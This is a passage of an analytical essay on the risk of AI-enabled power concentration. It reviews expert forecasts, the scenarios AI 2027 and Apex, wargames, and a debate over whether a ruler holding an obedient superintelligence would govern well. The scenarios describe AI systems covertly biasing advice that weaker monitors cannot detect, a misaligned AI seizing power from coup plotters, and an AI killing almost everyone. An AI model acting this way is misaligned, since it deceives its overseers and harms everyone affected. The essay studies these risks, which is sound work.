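Power centralisation ranks fourth, but the differences are too small for the order to matter. In a separate question, all the experts could name up to three risks that most worried them. Power centralisation came second with 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8 per cent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent.

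The experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the probability that power centralisation causes a catastrophe from 18 to 11 per cent. Only five risks, including this one, stayed above 10 per cent with such measures in place. One panellist called power centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

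The 18 per cent covers a wider range of outcomes by 2030 than global dictatorship. The study defined power centralisation broadly, as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair distribution and more inequality. "Catastrophic" included authoritarian lock-in, but also more than a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of world GDP. A panellist commenting on unemployment pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose that much in a year without work, even in a future that turned out well. Saeri and colleagues suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

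The paper reports the experts' final ratings but not how much these changed between rounds, so it is unclear how far the discussion brought the experts together. The later rounds also started with people's earlier answers filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. At the end, the experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks such as power centralisation that have no historical record.

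### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Very few people have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup, extreme concentration of power or lock-in. 80,000 Hours lists extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems but gives no figure. The available numbers are for related events.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers' mean estimate was an 18.3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. A few very high answers can pull the mean above the median like this.

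In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk, in which specialists debated superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on short-term questions about politics and economics. The median specialist in AI risk gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 per cent.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
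|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Delphi panel | Any catastrophic harm from power centralisation | September 2030 | Mean 18%, or 11% with practical measures |
| Tournament specialists | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
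| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.4% |

The two means of 18 per cent match only by coincidence, since one covers five years and includes large financial losses, while the other has no deadline and concerns the fate of humanity. No row covers a human takeover separately. A researcher who expected a dictator to rule the world with obedient AI might have counted this as a loss of human power, or might not have, because a human would still be in charge.

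Adding separate estimates of human and AI takeover would not give a reliable total either. A reader commenting on Forethought's report argues that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it much easier for a misaligned system to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI then turned on them, one forecaster might count the event as a human takeover and another as an AI takeover.

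Ordinary coups are easier to forecast because there have been hundreds of them. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Beger and Ward, 2017) used statistical models to give each of 161 countries a percentage chance of a coup attempt that year. It named Thailand, Burundi, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad as examples of higher-risk countries. The best-known coup of 2017 removed Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, which was not among these examples. One such case does not discredit the models, because even a high-risk country usually has no coup in a given year. Researchers can check the percentages against many countries and years, which they cannot do for forecasts of AI-enabled coups.

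### How long institutions might have

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. For when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the equivalent date was 2098. Occupations consist mostly of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view. The previous survey showed the same pattern, with dates of 2047 and 2116. 80,000 Hours notes that several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years.

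For comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027, almost seven years later. That is longer than the company heads' forecasts would allow, though a date of 2042 would leave time for two such laws in succession. Institutions may also have less time than any of these dates suggest, because AI that automates research could give one developer a large lead before machines can do every other job.

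Many economists expect rapid technical progress without a comparable economic upheaval. Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed about 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. According to Swedroe, in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, 61 per cent of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for growth was only 2.5 per cent a year. Klement adds in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that even when respondents were told to assume rapid progress, only those from the AI industry expected growth above 4 per cent. If the majority is right, no country will outgrow the rest of the world this decade. The forecasts provide little evidence about hacking or secret loyalties, which could shift power without first affecting GDP.

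### Who answers, and how well they have done

Forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In 2016, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected machines that could do every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, the forecast was 2042, 19 years earlier. Changes in who replied may account for some of this, but twelve of those years came off between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just as ChatGPT became famous. The superforecasters also underestimated progress on one prominent test. In 2022, their median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

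These errors give some reason to expect powerful AI sooner than surveys suggest. They are much weaker evidence about what people would do with it, since a forecaster can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that courts and rival states would stop a coup.

The survey samples are far from perfect. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 authors from leading journals and conferences to take its survey, and about 10 per cent replied. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. These researchers may know the most about unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Klement suspects that AI specialists' optimism about growth is partly "talking your own book".

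People who work on AI risk have interests too, because their funding and attention depend on the risk seeming serious. The Delphi panel consisted of such specialists, some of whom volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers may be unusually worried. Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and just 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. This group probably underrepresents sceptics, since someone who thinks the idea is far-fetched is unlikely to spend years becoming an expert in it.

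Concern extends beyond that group. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could favour such a policy while thinking disaster quite unlikely.

### Scenarios and exercises

A written scenario describes one course of events in enough detail for readers to look for gaps. It cannot measure probability, because each added detail makes the exact story less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the previous ones have happened, has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Yet detail can make a story more convincing. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, most participants thought a politically active woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller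 than a bank teller.

The best-known scenario about superintelligence is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its research, China steals one of its models, and the company's staff find signs that their newest system is misaligned. A small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company keeps developing AI at full speed, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI that obeys. This leaves the committee in control of superintelligence, so even the happier ending depends on a few people choosing not to abuse their position.

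80,000 Hours wrote a scenario to illustrate extreme concentration of power, and stresses that it is made up and very stylised. In the scenario, a company called Apex automates AI research in 2029, and the US government merges the country's AI projects under a nine-member council on which Apex gets three seats. By 2032, AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company, and weaker models cannot detect the bias. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with its rival Paradox, the systems predict economic collapse and the attempt fails. By 2035, the two companies' executives could seize control openly, but do not need to.

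Sienicki and Sienicki ask that such stories explain why the means of correction fail, and this one mostly does. The other council members rely on advice that Apex controls, and Paradox has no reason to expose a bias that helps its own merger. The story is less convincing about the rest of the world. Chinese developers begin their own intelligence explosion within months of Apex, yet by 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The scenario leaves out whatever must have stopped China. Even with other countries stagnant, if the United States began with a quarter of world output, tripling its economy would raise its share to only half.

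Tabletop exercises test a scenario by having several people play governments and companies that respond to each other. A player can refuse a deal or leak a secret that a single author would have kept safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Races between developers repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a theft could erase a lead.

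The organisers write the rules, however, and rules that let a small technical lead grow quickly will encourage players to race. Players also risk nothing, whereas a real general who joined a failed coup could be executed. If 20 of the 43 games had ended in a coup, that would not mean the real chance was near 47 per cent. Exercises are more useful for finding weak safeguards. A government could ask one team to get round a rule that several officials must approve any use of force, and see which official the team tried to replace first.

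## Whether a ruler with secure power would govern well

The happier ending of *AI 2027* leaves a small committee in control of an obedient superintelligence. Whether that is a happy ending depends on how people behave when nobody can remove them from power. Some people expect such rulers to govern well, because a ruler with nothing to fear and nothing to gain from cruelty has little reason to be cruel.

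### The argument for secure power

The alignment researcher Seth Herd makes this case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He accepts that powerful people have often done terrible things, but thinks their circumstances explain most of it. A king who lost his throne might be tortured to death along with his family, so he had reason to crush anyone who might take it. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese because he wanted their rubber. Rulers also acted on bad information. A Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks that under dictatorships, famines from mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though this depends on how one counts deaths a ruler foresaw and accepted.

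A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would face none of these pressures. The system would protect him, produce wealth without anyone's labour and answer his questions truthfully. Generosity would cost him very little. If world output grew a thousandfold and he spent 1 per cent of it on everyone else, each person alive today would receive about $135,000 a year.

Herd also claims that "secure power probably purifies", because the ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect. He would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and could ask an honest adviser whether the criticism was fair. Herd expects most people in that position to end up wanting others to live freely and well, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects.

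He puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99 per cent. His estimate for very bad ones is 1 to 10 per cent, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist or lack empathy. He counts an outcome as good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would on the whole approve of it.

Herd admits that these are guesses and that he has found almost no other close analysis of the question. Everything he knows about Russian serfdom, his most detailed historical example, comes from asking two AI models. He also concedes that leaders surround themselves with flatterers and might order their AI to flatter them too. He would rather nobody built superintelligence until people had better plans for it.

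Someone could accept his probabilities and still refuse the gamble. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome, worth 1, and a 5 per cent chance of a very bad one. If the very bad outcome is worth −10, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45. If it is worth −20, as permanent rule by a sadist with a superintelligence might well be, the expected value is −0.05.

### The companion essay

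*How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* presents a summary of Herd's case alongside an opposing statement by a writer who uses the name cousin_it. The two exchanged private drafts for about a month and revised their statements roughly ten times to answer each other, but still disagreed.

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse the less accountable their ruler was. Leopold treated Belgians well while his agents were brutalising the Congolese, so his character can't explain the difference. Herd would say that rubber does. But the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and it drove them off their land. A ruler with limitless resources would not need anyone's land either, but he might decide that he preferred some other creatures to the people he had, or try to remake people to suit his religion. cousin_it doubts that a wise AI would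 stop him, because rulers want advisers who obey.

Several rulers might also share the world and compete. Money that one of them spent on ordinary people couldn't be spent on competing, so the least generous would tend to win. Herd replies that such intense competition would probably be brief, and that even 1 per cent of a vastly larger economy would make people richer than they have ever been. That is a good reply if one ruler wins or the rivals reach a stable truce, but neither is certain.

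One commenter on Herd's essay objects that decent people are tempted too, and are decent because they won't hurt others for a small gain. Removing a bad person's temptations might improve his behaviour without improving his character. Herd answers that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, which is enough when helping others requires no sacrifice. This is a stronger defence of his claim that people would be well fed and housed than of his claim that the ruler would grow wiser. Another reader compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no difficulty unless he requests it.

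### Experiments on power

The Stanford prison experiment is the best-known evidence that power corrupts, but it is also among the weakest. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo had students act as guards and prisoners, and he stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that the organisers had coached the guards.

Many later experiments asked people to write about a time when they had power and then measured their behaviour. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had participants draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12 per cent of those who had recalled being powerless. Galinsky and colleagues took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. The replication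 project *Many Labs 3* (2016), which recruited from 20 university participant pools, found no such effect.

Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders divide payments between themselves and their followers, and leaders could take more by choosing an option that shrank the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders did so more often when they had more followers or more options. In a second study, of 240 people, those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. These leaders had complete control over the payments, so a struggle to keep their position can't explain their behaviour. But they still gained by taking from others, and Herd's ruler would not.

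Other results support Herd. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010) ran five experiments in which leaders mostly served their group. But when their position was unstable, leaders who craved dominance withheld useful information and excluded a skilled member who might have replaced them. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen (2009) found that powerful people became more aggressive when they felt incompetent, and that boosting their self-worth removed the effect. A secure ruler might therefore behave better than an insecure one, although he might not feel competent beside a superintelligence that outperformed him at everything.

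Power also seems to affect some people differently from others. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) let participants take up to 10 points each from a shared pool. After writing about an ordinary day, people took about 6.5 points, however important being moral was to their view of themselves. After writing about having power, those for whom being moral mattered little took about 7.5, and those for whom it mattered a lot took about 5.5. The experiment asked people to recall having power, the method that failed in the replication, so it needs repeating.

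The simplest test of how generous people are when they answer to no one is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of more than a hundred papers found that people gave away 28 per cent on average, and that over a third gave nothing. A ruler who gave away 28 per cent of an enormous economy would make everybody rich. But a ruler could also take from people, and John List (2007) found that the proportion of players who gave anything roughly halved when the rules also let them take a dollar from the other person.

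No experiment has made people so rich that they could be generous at no cost to themselves, so the closest evidence comes from billionaires. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion they could give each year without reducing their wealth. So great wealth doesn't make most people give most of it away, but Herd's argument about material comfort only requires them to give a small percentage.

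### Who reaches power

According to Forethought, the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Herd thinks such people are modestly worse than the average person.

Research on ordinary leaders finds that people with narcissistic or psychopathic tendencies are slightly more likely to become leaders. A 2015 meta-analysis by Emily Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 for narcissism, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues found one of about 0.07 for psychopathic tendencies. Both are weak, and even the larger explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in who becomes a leader. However, these studies mostly covered managers and students, and a head of state has passed through many more rounds of selection.

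Suppose that 1 per cent of people are malevolent, and that they are twice as likely as others to get through each of four stages on the way to the top. They are then 2⁴, or 16, times as likely to reach it, and they make up 16/(16 + 99), or about 14 per cent, of those who do. If they are only 1.5 times as likely to get through each stage, they make up about 5 per cent. Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent is therefore reasonable if selection is mild, but too low if the path to power strongly favours ruthlessness.

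Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) compared autocrats with other political leaders, using experts' ratings of more than 150 leaders. The few autocrats in the sample scored lower on agreeableness and higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the experts knew what these leaders had done in office and may have based their ratings partly on that, which would make the ratings weaker evidence of why the leaders acted as they did.

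People who seize power also tend to be less scrupulous than people who merely hold it, because many decent people would refuse to seize it. Herd suggests that an AI might persuade good people to take over by showing them that the alternatives were worse. But it could persuade self-righteous people just as easily.

### What dictators' records can show

No past dictator had the security that Herd describes. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups. Political scientists have also found very consistently that governments respond to challenges with repression. This fits the claim that fear causes much of dictators' cruelty.

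A ruler whose power is secure can still feel threatened. Stalin had defeated all his main rivals by 1930, but his worst purges came in 1937 and 1938. A ruler who depended on a superintelligence could worry that it was secretly disloyal, or that an aide had found a way to control it.

Mao's record counts against the idea that good information would prevent disasters. His Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Officials sent him false harvest figures, but in July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the campaign's failures. Mao dismissed Peng and continued the campaign. An honest superintelligence would have told Mao much the same thing as Peng, and he could have ordered it to stop criticising the campaign.

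These cases can neither refute nor confirm Herd's optimistic prediction, because it is about conditions that have never existed.

### Moral mistakes and the loss of a say

A well-meaning ruler could still have badly mistaken moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that accepted some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, often without seeing that these were wrong. Many of those wrongs ended partly because the victims protested, went on strike and organised. If a ruler didn't depend on other people's work or support, such protest would succeed only if it persuaded him.

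Some victims can't protest, and Forethought gives the example of digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude. A democracy might overlook them too, but its citizens could campaign on their behalf and replace the government. If a single ruler decided that such minds did not matter, the mistake could last as long as he ruled.

Many people would also object to such rule even if the ruler made no mistakes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, everyone under a ruler they cannot remove is unfree, however pleasant their lives. Under Herd's standard of a good outcome, this would matter only if people disapproved, and a ruler with a very persuasive AI could prevent them from disapproving. 80,000 Hours also considers it a harm to have no meaningful say in the decisions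 that shape one's life.

### Whether very good futures are a narrow target

MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, which includes both essays with Moorhouse, sets a higher standard than Herd's. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as valuable as the best that humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering. Even this world might fall far short if, say, its people misunderstood what makes a life go well, mistreated digital minds or left most of space unused.

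Their toy model makes the value of a future the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The figures they give are consistent with five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor then averages 0.5, but the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of only 0.07.

The score depends heavily on the decision to multiply the factors. If value were their average instead, the same future would score 0.74. A critical response, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which matter a great deal when the ruler might be a sadist. The standard is also demanding. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best future only if a coin toss between the best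 future and extinction would be better than a guaranteed utopia. Many people would refuse that toss, and the two authors accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

If the target is narrow, a ruler would have to aim at it deliberately. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect a global dictator to do so, even after enough reflection, although Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts did. The dictator would have to want whatever is best, even if it turned out to be something he now dislikes, whereas politicians usually pick advisers who already share their outlook. If there are objective moral truths, he might find them alien and ignore them, or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who reflect will probably reach different conclusions. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, provided humanity survives,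 at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

*The value of moral diversity*, also from Forethought, examines how many people should hold power to achieve a near-best future. In one of its models, 1 person in 10,000 would devote distant galaxies to whatever is truly best, another 1 in 10,000 would want them for something incompatible, and everyone else would hardly care what happened to them. The value of the future is the share of those galaxies that goes to the first kind of person. With a single ruler, the expected value is 0.01 per cent of the best possible. It rises to about 1 per cent with 100 powerholders and 43 per cent with 10,000, then levels off at 50 per cent as the number grows further.

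Having more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them would destroy everything. When the models account for this and other effects, the optimal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, though the author's best guess is that the true number is higher. The rates are guesses, and the models assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, whereas a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* also tentatively favours spreading power fairly widely, because more people could then pool resources for causes they all care about a little.

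### The choice between dangers

Herd accepts a single ruler mainly because he fears the alternative more. If millions of people had AI that could design new weapons and build still better AI, one of them might use it to kill on a vast scale. If a million people had such systems, and each had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 per cent a year, or roughly 50 per cent over 70 years. Defences that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would cut the 70-year risk to about 0.7 per cent.

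The disagreement is therefore largely about whether defence can keep up with new weapons. cousin_it expects it to, because everyone else's technology advances too. Someone's AI could cure a virus that another person had made in a basement, and a police drone could shoot down an assassin's drone. cousin_it adds that, even now, only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons. Herd answers that defence would have to work against every kind of weapon a superintelligence could invent, since a single exception might be enough. He seems right that defence would have to work against all of them, but nobody knows whether such an exception exists.

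Surveillance strict enough to prevent hidden weapons projects would concentrate power, so power that was widely distributed at first might not stay that way. A single ruler would prevent such projects by removing everyone who could threaten the world, but those people could also have restrained him.

The two writers agree more than their essays suggest. Herd notes that cousin_it warns against giving superintelligence to an elite, that he himself warns against giving it to everybody, and that people could reject both. Both writers would prefer not to build it, or to build a system that follows human values instead of particular people's orders. Herd also thinks that sharing today's models widely probably makes the world safer, and he argues for concentrating control only over AI that can improve itself or create weapons of mass destruction.

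### Arrangements in between

Most people who take both dangers seriously look for a way to limit the number of superintelligent systems without giving them to one person.

| Arrangement | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| A coalition of states runs the only superintelligence | Members can detect secret projects, and none can seize the shared system |
| A small council must agree on every major order | The system refuses orders from one member or faction, and the members are not all alike |
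| Everyone can use a restricted system | Users can't get round the restrictions, and the operator can't lift them for himself |
| Voters or a legislature direct a few systems | The systems carry out the vote honestly and don't manipulate it |
| Many parties jointly run automated monitoring for weapons | Encryption can hide private information from the monitors without hiding weapons |

A council offers the most protection against a malevolent ruler. If each of five members independently has a 5 per cent chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least three are is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single ruler. The improvement shrinks if the members come from the same company or administration, because whatever brought one ruthless person to the top probably brought the others. Requiring unanimity would make abuse harder still, but would also let one member block the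 correction of a mistake. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, especially if the system ensured that no member could gain from a power struggle within the group.

A coalition of states could represent far more people and would draw its leaders from several political systems. But its members might include dictatorships, and a government that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first. Countries outside the coalition would have to accept its monopoly voluntarily or be forced to. Its members would also have to agree to share power before any of them had a decisive lead, because a state with such a lead would have little reason to agree.

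Restricted public access is closest to what AI companies do now. It lets people benefit from a powerful system without letting them build weapons with it, but it doesn't settle who sets the restrictions. One participant in the debate wants the public to choose them democratically, and to make it much harder for a company, a hacker or a head of state to take control of the system.

Some of these arrangements would also be easier to reverse than others. A coalition or council could share its power more widely once better defences existed, but nobody could recall a weapon design that millions of people had already copied. This is a reason to start with too few controllers rather than too many, provided there are enough to stop any one of them from making the arrangement permanent.
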